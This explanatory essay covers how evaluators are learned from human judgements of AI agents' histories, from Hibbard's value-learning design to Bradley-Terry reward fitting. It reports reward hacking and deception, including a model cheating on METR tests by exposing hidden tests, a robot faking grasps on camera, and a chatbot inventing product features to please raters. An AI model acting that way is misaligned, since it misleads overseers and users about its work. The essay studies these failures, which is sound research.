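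(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.475

The division is needed because the sums leave out the runs without an answer. Leaving them out is harmless if people fail to answer for reasons unrelated to the question, such as a ringing phone, but if people tend to go silent when a future horrifies them, it would make such futures look better than they are.

For small children, Hibbard uses the answers from models of their parents or guardians. The agent questions the models in ordinary language, so the designers don't have to look inside them.

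Hibbard stresses that this differs from asking people to write down their values. Someone writing a list thinks of only a few situations, but the agent can use a model of that person to rate an enormous number of histories the person never considered. The shop manager who writes "never pay before establishing the fault" may not have thought about couriers' damage reports, but the agent could still use its model of the manager to rate a history that contains such a report.

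That answers the complaint that a written list will always be incomplete. But the person model's ratings of unfamiliar histories are predictions, and the only way to check one is to ask the real manager, who has never thought about the case either and may make up an answer on the spot. A perfect model would also reproduce the manager's faults. For example, Johansson and colleagues found that people will sincerely defend choices they never made. Hibbard expects the inconsistencies of individuals to cancel out when the agent averages over many people. Averaging would cancel random inconsistencies, but it would not remove a bias that most people share.

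### Films of possible lives

The formula above has the agent use the ratings a person would give in the future. Hibbard noticed that the agent could then raise its score by making people easier to please, so he changed the design to have the model of the present person rate the future.

To show that future to the present person, Hibbard proposes connecting two copies of the model, one of them run forward in time. The modelled person of today explores the future through an interactive simulation with pictures and sound, then gives it a numerical rating.

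*"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019) describes a similar idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who suggests in his book *Human Compatible* that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. Hibbard would rather let people explore these futures, because a film shows only what its maker chose to include, whereas someone exploring can check on their children. But the visitor in Hibbard's design is also a model, so the benefit depends on that model correctly predicting what the person would want to check.

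Russell also expects machines to learn a separate model of each person's preferences. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes him as saying that this could in principle mean billions of models, and that the machine should know its predictions are "highly uncertain and incomplete". Hibbard thinks his agent meets this condition because it knows nothing about people's preferences until it learns a model. But the agent then uses only the most probable program and averages each person's possible answers into one number. It would treat a person who will certainly say 0.5 the same as a person who is equally likely to say 0 or 1. A machine that tracked this difference would have a reason to ask the second person.

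A less obvious difficulty is that Hibbard's notation has people rate whole histories, but his simulation shows them only a short interval at the end of each possible future. A manager who explored the last few minutes of the pay-first case would find a closed file and a customer with 40 euros. Because the agent adds up ratings from every step, the manager's model would also see the payment as it happened, but it might not see that the assistant had not yet asked about the fault.

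### Combining the ratings

Averaging is the obvious way to combine people's ratings. Hibbard compares the 0-to-1 scale to "one person, one vote", because nobody can add more than 1 to the total. He grants that adding up different people's ratings has no rigorous basis, but says that without some way to combine them, a powerful AI would make one person a dictator.

The scale limits each person's influence but does not make it equal. Someone whose ratings run from 0.4 to 0.6 has a fifth as much influence as someone who uses the whole range.

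An average can also favour a future that is terrible for somebody. Suppose three people rate future X at 1, 1 and 0.1, and all three rate future Y at 0.65.

| Rule | Future X | Future Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.65 | X |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.65 | Y |
| Mean of log2(1 + rating) | 0.713 | 0.722 | Y |

The minimum comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that economic inequalities should be of the greatest benefit to the worst off. Hibbard considered this rule and rejected it, partly because an agent that used it would help only the least contented person, and no society works that way. The rule also fails if even one person rates every future at 0, because the minimum is then always 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one future to another.

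Hibbard assigns a rating of 0 to anyone the model predicts will be dead, because the agent could otherwise raise its score by letting dissatisfied people die and drop out of the calculation. But under the minimum rule, a single death that the agent couldn't prevent would keep the score at 0.

Hibbard's compromise is to put each rating through a curve before averaging. The curve must rise, so that a higher rating always counts for more, and must flatten as it rises, so that improving a bad life counts for more than improving a good one. He compares it to progressive taxation. He didn't choose a particular curve, but log2(1 + rating) meets the conditions and is twice as steep at 0 as at 1.

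How much this protects a minority depends on the curve, the number of people and their ratings. If a fourth person also rates X at 1 and Y at 0.65, X again scores higher under the logarithm, by 0.784 to 0.722. Even with three people, X scores higher if the unhappy person's rating rises from 0.1 to 0.13. A steeper curve would keep Y ahead in more of these cases, but the design doesn't determine how steep it should be. In 2019 Hibbard called the curve "a hack" and said there seemed to be no good theoretical answer.

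Russell is less worried about disagreement. Gardels reports Russell's argument that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities automatically respects different cultures, because an action that affects only one group will reflect only that group's values. The argument holds if people care only about their own lives, but in Hibbard's design people may rate a future on any grounds, including how strangers in it worship or raise their children.

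### Muehlhauser's objections

In his exchange with Hibbard, Luke Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligent machine could learn what people value, but objected that this ability doesn't give it any reason to serve those values. He argued that billions of possible goals would lead a very capable machine to wipe people out, and that giving the first such machine the right goal would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

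Hibbard first replied that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values, but this doesn't address whether it would be motivated to act on them. His design meets that objection on paper, because the acting agent's goal is a calculation on people's ratings, and an agent that works as defined has no other motive. Muehlhauser would probably reply, as he did to the general idea, that most of the difficulty lies in building a machine that really pursues such a goal. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution, and he doesn't explain how to train a system that has this goal and no other.

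Muehlhauser had also asked what counts as a value and who counts as human, with infants, people with severe brain injuries and people with computer implants as hard cases. Hibbard's design defines a value as whatever number a person would give when asked. The people who count are those on a list that the designers compile, and Hibbard suggests that the people on it could later decide by consensus whom to add. These definitions are precise enough for a machine, but that doesn't make them right. If the first list left out people with severe brain injuries, those people would have no say in whether they were added later. Asking what number people would give today also rules out the reflection that Muehlhauser thought might matter.

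Hibbard's main defence was that the details don't matter much for the worst case. He argued that almost everyone would rate human extinction close to the bottom of the scale, so any sensible way of combining ratings would too, and the agent would avoid it. Muehlhauser answered that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many think extinction would be better than the way things are, at least if it came without much suffering. He cited David Benatar's book *Better Never to Have Been*. Hibbard changed his wording from "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" and said Benatar doesn't represent human values.

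Hibbard seems right on this point if the agent averages people's ratings and only a small minority favour extinction, though neither man gave figures for how many do. A few such people would barely affect the mean of eight billion ratings. Under the minimum rule, however, one person who rated every future with living people at 0 would make survival score no better than extinction.

His conclusion that the agent would never cause extinction is too strong, though, because the agent weighs risks. Suppose one plan gives everyone a life they rate at 0.9 but carries a 1% chance of extinction, rated 0. Its expected rating is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. A safe plan with a life rated at 0.85 scores lower, so the agent takes the gamble. People who would never accept that gamble could prevent it by rating the two lives almost equally, but then they would have almost no influence on which life they got. They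 might also rate a future lower because the agent had gambled to reach it, but only if the simulation showed them the gamble.

Muehlhauser's last point was that extinction isn't the only future worth avoiding. People could end up in zoos, or lobotomised, or the AI could fill the solar system with tiny minds that replay the single most amazing experience for ever. Hibbard's design should handle the zoos, because its models of present people would give them a low rating. The tiny minds are harder, because anyone who explored only a short interval at the end of that future would find somebody having the most amazing experience possible. They would have to look at much more of the history to see what was wrong.

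Hibbard said throughout that he worried more about the political danger of an AI serving a few rich and powerful people than about an AI failing to understand human values. The equations can't prevent an AI from serving only a few people, because whoever builds the agent compiles the list. In a 2015 interview with Muehlhauser, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he mentioned giving some people's values more weight, for example to reward those who develop AI.

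### The design cannot be computed as written

Hibbard says that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources available in this universe. He proves that the search for the best program would eventually finish, because a program that lists the recorded observations always fits them perfectly, and a longer program cannot beat it. But the agent would still have to try every program up to the length of that list. If the list takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the number of programs to try has 302 digits.

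Rating the futures is almost as bad. With 40 possible steps at each turn, the refund assistant has about 10^16 possible ten-step histories, and rating each one with models of eight billion people would take nearly 10^26 ratings. Summing over each person's possible answers would require still more computation.

Hibbard suggests replacing full sums with random sampling, and one model of everything with separate modules for separate people. Both techniques are standard, but they change what his arguments cover. The proof that the observing agent reports accurately applies to an exact search. An agent that samples only a few futures might also miss a rare one, say one in a hundred, that ends in disaster.

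### Virtual democracy

Other researchers have since built small versions of the voting part. In virtual democracy, designers learn a model of each voter's preferences, then decide new cases by combining the votes the models predict. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from 1.3 million website visitors about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They fitted a model to each visitor's choices and then combined the models into one.

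*WeBuildAI*, the food charity study, belongs to the same line of work. Its learned models predicted 83% of people's new choices. They use only a few listed factors, so they can vote only on options that someone has described using those factors.

Prediction errors affect some voting rules more than others. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) favoured the Borda count, in which voters give more points to the options they rank higher. They proved that it tends to pick the same winner from noisy predictions as from people's real preferences, while a large family of rules based on majority votes between pairs of options lacks this property. Hibbard's minimum rule would presumably handle prediction errors badly, because with billions of person models, the lowest rating would probably come from whichever model was most wrong.

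### How accurate person models are

Language models let researchers build models of people that can answer almost any question. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. To simulate a participant, they gave a language model the whole transcript and told it to answer as that person. They compared its answers with the participant's own on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

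The simulations matched 69% of the participants' answers. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their own answers. Park and colleagues divided 69% by 81% and reported a normalised accuracy of 85%.

In a later revision of the study, they added each participant's answers to other survey questions and more baselines.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
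|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics only | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Normalising makes the results look better than they are. The best simulation scores 92% when its accuracy is divided by people's own consistency, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% without using any information about individuals. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency the simulation closes. Before normalising, the most common answer scores 59.3%, the simulation 72.8%, and the participants themselves 79.5%, so the simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap. This is still a real achievement, because simulations given only people's demographics barely improved on the most common answer.

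The simulations were worse at predicting behaviour in five economic games that the participants played for real money, including one about how much to share with a stranger. No simulation built by prompting a language model predicted their choices more closely than the group's average choice did, and the extra interviews and surveys didn't help. The simulated players came closer than the real ones to the choices that maximise earnings. If models of people share this tendency, they might approve of futures that the real people would find ungenerous.

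Studies of digital twins, another name for person models, use long questionnaires instead of interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 Americans. Its twins matched people's answers 87% as well as people matched their own earlier answers. The twins' absolute accuracy was about 72%, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used the same people's data to predict their answers to questions unlike the ones in the dataset. Twins with the full data, which included 500 of each person's answers, had an average accuracy of 74.8%. Twins with only demographics had 74.6%, a difference that could easily be chance, and random answers had 62.9%. The full data did improve the correlation between twins and people, but it remained modest. The small gain in accuracy is discouraging for Hibbard's design, which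 relies on models of people to judge histories those people never considered.

Accuracy and correlation measure different things, and *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also distinguishes two kinds of correlation. The first is calculated across people for a single question, and shows whether the twins differ from each other in the way the people do. The second is calculated across questions for a single person, and shows whether the twin reproduces that person's pattern of answers. Hibbard's acting agent mostly needs the second kind, because it has to know which futures each person prefers. If the manager's model rates everything 0.1 too high, a plain average will still put the futures in the right order.

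Simulated people differ from each other too little, which is a more worrying fault. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the best simulations' survey answers had 87% of the real spread, and those from simulations based on demographics alone had 70%. In future X, reducing the spread to 87% would pull the ratings of 1, 1 and 0.1 towards their average, to about 0.96, 0.96 and 0.18. The plain average stays at 0.70, but the mean of log2(1 + rating) rises from 0.713 to 0.727, above future Y's 0.722, so the agent would now choose X. Hibbard added the curve to protect people like the third one, and it fails here because the person models underestimate how unhappy that person is.

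## Choosing what the judges see and what they answer

Models of managers can't yet replace managers, so the shop has to show some histories to real people and record what they think. It has to decide how much of each history to show, from what viewpoint, how long after the events to ask, and what kind of answer to accept. All four decisions affect the judgements, and through them the evaluator.

### The result, a clip or the whole history

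Results are the quickest thing to judge, but METR (2026) had trouble relying on them when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

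METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives over 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from attempts that would look like successes to anyone who checked only the result.

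A judge who reads the whole history has a chance of catching this. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people judge 1,019 histories of AI agents operating computers and phones, some of them 100 steps long. The judges read every screenshot and action and all of the agent's written reasoning before they answered. They failed any agent that gave a correct answer without finding or checking it in the software. By that standard, a refund assistant fails if it tells a customer, without looking it up, that the lamp left the warehouse on Tuesday, even if that is true.

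Reading this carefully takes a long time. Three people judged each history, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each history in the final collection. In *Counsel* (2026), where people checked errors that an AI grader had flagged, a τ-bench history took about 20 minutes and a coding one about 30. At 20 minutes each, the manager's 200 histories would take about 67 hours. The manager will probably read the last history less carefully than the first, though these figures don't measure fatigue.

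Clips take far less time to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that contractors needed only three to five seconds to compare two short clips, so one person could make about 60,000 comparisons in 67 hours. Judges needed a while to work out what was happening in even a very short clip, so trimming it further saved little time. For longer clips, the judging time grew roughly in line with the length. The evaluator learned more from a longer clip than from a short one, but less per frame, so the researchers tried to use the shortest length at which the judging time had started to grow steadily.

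Showing judges short clips works well if everything that matters fits into a clip, as a robot's stride does. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human judgements, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A clip of the refund assistant paying 40 euros looks the same whether or not the assistant has already asked about the lamp. The judge would have to guess what came before, and might also guess what comes next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that people judge whole histories, to reduce errors from a wrong model of how people answer.

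### What the camera shows

A judge can watch a whole history and still miss what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people's judgements. Instead, it learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that judges could estimate depth.

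The lines improved v(h), the judges' view of the history h. If a real grasp and a fake one produce the same view, judges will approve of both, and the evaluator will learn to do the same, even if its own input includes the exact position of the gripper. Collecting more judgements from the same camera view would repeat the mistake.

Some things never appear in the view. Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots whose standard rewards include a penalty for large torques, or twisting the joints hard. People can't see torque in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty from the tasks. For a real robot whose joints wear out, somebody would have to display the torque on the screen or put the penalty back as a written rule.

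For an assistant that works in text, a transcript of only the conversation is like footage from a badly placed camera. If the assistant writes "I've checked your account", the judge can't tell whether it did. Showing the log of its actions next to its messages would fix this, but only if judges read the log. When Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI models as graders, the models relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots, and often passed agents that had announced success but failed. On the 284 hardest histories, the best grader was right less than 70% of the time. People may be harder to fool, but they also get tired of reading logs and may rely on the agent's summary instead.

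### Before or after the consequences

Shops usually ask for a rating as soon as the conversation ends, when customers know how the assistant treated them but not whether its advice was any good. Their rating therefore depends partly on what they expect to happen, and the assistant can influence that. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed hindsight simulation, which shows judges a simulated outcome before they answer. The simulation may be wrong, but if the simulator isn't given what the assistant said, the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by overselling.

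They tested this with a shopping chatbot. A customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see every product's features and the customer can't. The customer's true utility U is

- 0 if the customer buys nothing,
- −1 if the product fails the requirement,
- (cheapest price that meets the requirement) / (price paid) otherwise.

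If two televisions have 8K resolution, at 1,438 and 1,860 dollars, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was better. For each kind of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such judgements for training. When they trained the chatbot on judgements made right after the conversation, its satisfaction ratings rose while true utility fell below zero. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the judge saw the simulated outcome before judging, ratings and utility both rose.

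Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two chatbots. They rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and could return the product.

| Judgements used in training | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

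A shop that looked only at the first column would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The training judgements came from a model, but in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues tested with people, each with 30 participants, the majority preferred the same conversation as the model. A bigger limitation is that the consequences were simple. Participants learned one fact, whether the product did what they needed. If easy refunds teach customers to report a broken lamp every month, the simulator would have to predict months of behaviour. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture such long chains of cause and effect.

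Hindsight can also make judges too generous. A manager who knows that the pay-first history ended well may forgive the assistant for a payment that was only lucky. To avoid this, the manager could see several answers the customer might have given, including one where the lamp is fine, and judge the decision to pay against all of them.

### Ratings, choices and reasons

A judge can rate a history after reading only that one, and two bad histories can both get low ratings. But one manager may give a 7 to a history that another would give a 5. To make a choice, a judge has to read two histories, and the choice doesn't show how much better the winner was or whether either was acceptable. Christiano and colleagues still preferred choices, because they found it much easier for people to be consistent about which clip was better than about what score a clip deserved.

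Choices and ratings can also contradict each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites 1971 work by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people chose A over B but rated B higher. A designer who switches from choices to ratings might therefore get an evaluator that ranks some histories in the opposite order.

Judges can make more choices in the same reading time if they compare several things at once. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had people compare three summaries of the same passage, so they read the passage once and made three choices. Those choices carry at most log2(6), or about 2.58, bits of information rather than three, because only six of the eight possible combinations are consistent rankings. If each history takes 20 minutes to read, comparing two takes 40 minutes and gives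 one choice, while comparing three takes an hour and gives three choices, though the judge has to keep all three histories in mind.

Christiano and colleagues also let judges answer that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them, so judges didn't have to make up a preference. The researchers recorded a tie as half a win for each clip and discarded the pairs that judges couldn't compare.

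A graded scale shows how strongly people prefer one response to another, which a plain choice does not. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared AI responses on a five-point scale that ran from one response being much better to the other being much better. Ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated 59% of their slight preferences (17 of 29) and 74% of the rest. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models.

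Self-agreement of 68% also limits how well any evaluator can do. Suppose a judge has a usual answer to each pair and gives it with probability p, independently each time. Two answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8. Even an evaluator that always predicted the judge's usual answer would be right about only 80% of single answers. If some pairs are harder than others, the limit is a little lower.

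Judges can also explain their choices. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 choices between clips of a simulated off-road vehicle. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, so judges compared only the driving. They ticked one or more reasons for each choice, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The evaluator learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, with errors about reasons counting a fifth as much as errors about choices.

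Vehicles trained on the task reward plus this evaluator reached the goal without a collision 77.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the task reward alone. That shows some benefit from human feedback, but not how much the reasons added. Reasons should help most when the histories differ in several ways. If the manager prefers a history in which the assistant asked first, apologised and wrote less, a plain choice doesn't reveal which of these mattered.

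Judges who pick reasons from a list still can't give one that isn't on it. Nayak and colleagues collected reasons only for the winning clip, so their data leave out what was wrong with the losing one. People also invent reasons that they sincerely believe, as the choice blindness experiments showed. It helps to ask judges for evidence that others can check. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), judges of failed computer tasks had to cite the steps that supported each label.

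### How often judges agree

Recent benchmarks for AI agents give figures on judging whole histories. Judges reviewed phone agents in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), computer agents facing safety risks in *LPS-Bench* (2026), and long failed histories in *LongRCA Bench* (2026). The table also includes the computer tasks from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* and the book summaries.

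| Source | Question | How often two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | Did the agent meet the safety criterion written for this case? | 97% |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Did the agent complete the whole task? | 89% to 99%, depending on the agent |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Did the agent succeed? | 88% |
| Wu and colleagues | Which summary of the book is better? | nearly 80% |
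| *LongRCA Bench* | Which role in the system was responsible for the failure? | 66% |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Which step was the root cause? | 40% |

Judges agree well on whether an agent did what someone asked, and less well on which of two things is better. They agree least on where a long history went wrong. In 38% of the pairs of answers in *LongRCA Bench*, the two judges picked steps more than 20 apart. These questions also differ in how many answers they allow, and judges picking among dozens of steps have many more ways to disagree than judges answering yes or no.

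Raw agreement can flatter the judges if nearly all the answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is how often the judges agreed and c is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them says yes. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, judges agreed on 98.6% of one agent's histories, with a kappa of 0.86, and on 89.2% of another's, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 90% agreement for the first agent and 53% for the second. The judges did almost as well on the second as on the first, although the raw figures are nine points apart.

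How researchers treat disputed cases also matters. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people looked for the critical error in each history, and the researchers kept only the 86 histories where at least two picked the same step. They measured agreement on those 86, so the result is higher than it would have been on everything the judges read. Sun and colleagues instead drew most of their hard test set from histories their judges had disagreed on. A shop should also keep its disputed refunds, because those are probably the cases its evaluator will get wrong.

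High agreement doesn't make the judges right. Two people watching the robot through the same camera would have agreed that it was holding the object, even though it wasn't.

### Histories too long for one judge

A refund takes four steps, but an assistant that runs the shop's complaints desk for a month produces a history that nobody will read. Wu and colleagues faced this problem with summaries of novels. The novels averaged over 100,000 words, and a person needed more than 12 hours to read one before judging its summary.

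They divided the judging as follows:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages.
2. A model summarises each passage. It also sees summaries of earlier parts, for context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. This repeats, usually for two more rounds, until one summary covers the whole book.
4. At any point in this process, a judge can compare two candidate summaries. The judge checks them only against the text that the model had just summarised.

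A judge near the top therefore reads summaries of summaries and never the book itself. This made each judgement more than 50 times faster. Judges took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and a minute and a half to make each comparison.

Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 new books in full and rate the summaries. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but on average the model's were much worse. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work on any separate part, because errors accumulated as summaries were combined. If a low-level summary is wrong, a judge at a higher level will approve a summary that faithfully repeats the mistake. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage.

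Splitting also loses small details that matter only when taken together. Wu and colleagues give the example of details that build up to love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary. In the shop, a customer might report one broken lamp a month. Each month's summary would mention at most an ordinary refund, so the judge at the top would never see the pattern. Wu and colleagues wanted judges to be able to return to the original text, but their models could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel, which largely removes that obstacle.

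For long agent histories, researchers now mostly give judges the complete record and some help reviewing it. In the phone-agent benchmark, judges could watch a video of each history or go through it screenshot by screenshot. *Counsel* shows a person the full history alongside the errors an AI grader flagged, and the person decides whether each flag is right. But *Counsel* includes only histories in which a grader flagged something, so it can't show how often graders missed an error completely. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers looked for false claims in the work of industrial agents. They spent 8 to 12 minutes on each file, which included a model's verdict on what kind of false claim the agent had made and where.

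That is quick, but a tired reviewer who has already seen the verdict may just agree with it. *AURA-Eval* (2026) avoided this by hiding the AI grader's labels until people had finished. It also stored each person's original answer separately from the final label, so disagreements stayed on record. A shop could combine the two approaches by having managers judge first, then showing them the flags and recording any change of mind. The flags are worth showing if managers often change their verdict because of something real they had overlooked.

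### Signs of poor judgements

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether answers are consistent before training on them. When they removed the least consistent judges from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points out of 100. Removing judges also changes whose opinions count, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily better, but a dataset that shifts this much is a poor basis for an evaluator. The following signs should worry a designer:

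- The same judge gives different answers to the same pair a few days later. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) suggests tying judges' pay to this test, although a judge who always picks the longer answer would pass it.
- Answers change when the designer swaps the order of the two histories or rewords the question.
- Judges answer faster than anyone could read. Liang and colleagues removed people who finished a five-minute task in under 90 seconds.
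- Judges are consistent but mean different things by the question. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean kind, repeating the question won't reveal it, but asking them to explain might.
- Verdicts change when judges see the action log, a second camera angle or what happened next.
- Judges almost never overrule the AI grader that assists them.
- Agreement looks high only because someone removed the disputed cases first.

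## Fitting an evaluator to judgements of histories

Once the shop trusts its managers' answers, it has a list of pairs of histories and the one a manager preferred in each pair. Fitting an evaluator means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until its scores predict those preferences.

### From choices to scores

Write f(h) for the evaluator's score of history h. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a judge prefers history A to history B:

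P(A over B) = e^f(A) / (e^f(A) + e^f(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(A) − f(B)))

The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when they are equal and rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose a judge compares A and B ten times and prefers A eight times. The odds are 4 to 1, so e^(f(A) − f(B)) = 4, and the difference in scores is ln 4, or about 1.39.

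Training finds this difference by minimising a loss, which is large when the evaluator gave a low probability to what the judge actually answered:

loss = −Σ [y · ln P(A over B) + (1 − y) · ln P(B over A)]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and y is 1 if the judge preferred A, 0 if the judge preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie. For the ten answers above, three possible differences give these losses:

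| f(A) − f(B) | Predicted chance of preferring A | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.93 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 5.00 |
| 3 | 95% | 6.49 |

A difference of 3 fits the eight answers for A better than 1.39 does, but it makes the two answers for B so unlikely that the total loss is higher.

Judges see most pairs only once. With a single answer for A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so unconstrained training would push the scores apart without limit. Christiano and colleagues penalised large parameters and assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted chance between 5% and 95%. The scores then depend on this assumption as well as on the answers. Eight answers out of ten for A now imply odds of 5 to 1 when the judge is not answering at random, and so a score difference of ln 5, or about 1.61.

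The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged, so the shop can't tell from a score of 2 whether a history was acceptable. The formula also makes strong predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If judges prefer A to B by 4 to 1 and B to C by 4 to 1, it predicts that they prefer A to C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. The fitting method assumes that people choose this way, but they may not.

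If judges give ratings instead of choices, designers usually minimise the squared difference between the score and the rating. Christiano and colleagues used simulated judges to compare fitting to ratings with fitting to choices. On robot tasks, fitting to choices worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

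### The 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. In the first, an agent practised a task and learned to raise the reward predicted by the evaluator, a neural network. In the second, a program sent people pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. The third kept refitting the evaluator to all the answers so far. The people were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

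People made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. This took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time per task, and they judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

On the robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. On one task, people's answers worked better than answers a program had computed from the real reward, apparently because people had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

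On Atari games, agents trained on computed answers came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Answers from people usually worked about as well as computed ones or slightly worse. In the racing game Enduro they worked better, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, while the game gives points only for cars passed.

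The researchers also trained behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

This was good evidence that the method could work, but it didn't show precisely how well. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run. The researchers supplied the answers themselves for two of the robot tasks and for the new behaviours.

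One of their tests shows why the three processes had to run together. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents in Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The evaluator had been trained only on the agents' clumsy early play, so it had learned only part of what the game rewards. The shop's managers should therefore keep judging new histories as the assistant changes.

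To save human effort, the researchers also trained three evaluators on different random samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### What developers have kept and changed

Developers of chat assistants kept the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula and the loss, but changed the model that produces the score. The evaluator is now usually a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a number, and then fit the model to people's choices.

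Such a model processes the whole conversation before it gives a score. It is a transformer, a neural network that can use the other parts of a sequence when processing each part. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) explain in *Preference Transformer* that evaluators of text need this context because a fragment of language doesn't contain everything that matters to its quality.

Some developers have also dropped the separate evaluator. In direct preference optimisation, which Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, describe as a popular method, the policy itself supplies the score:

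f(h) = β · ln(π(h) / π_ref(h))

Here π(h) is the probability that the policy in training would produce the agent's side of h, π_ref(h) is the same probability for the policy before training, and β sets the scale. Training puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the scores differ by ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4, so the formula again predicts that judges prefer A 80% of the time. This saves a step, but it gives the shop a trained assistant and only an indirect way to score other histories.

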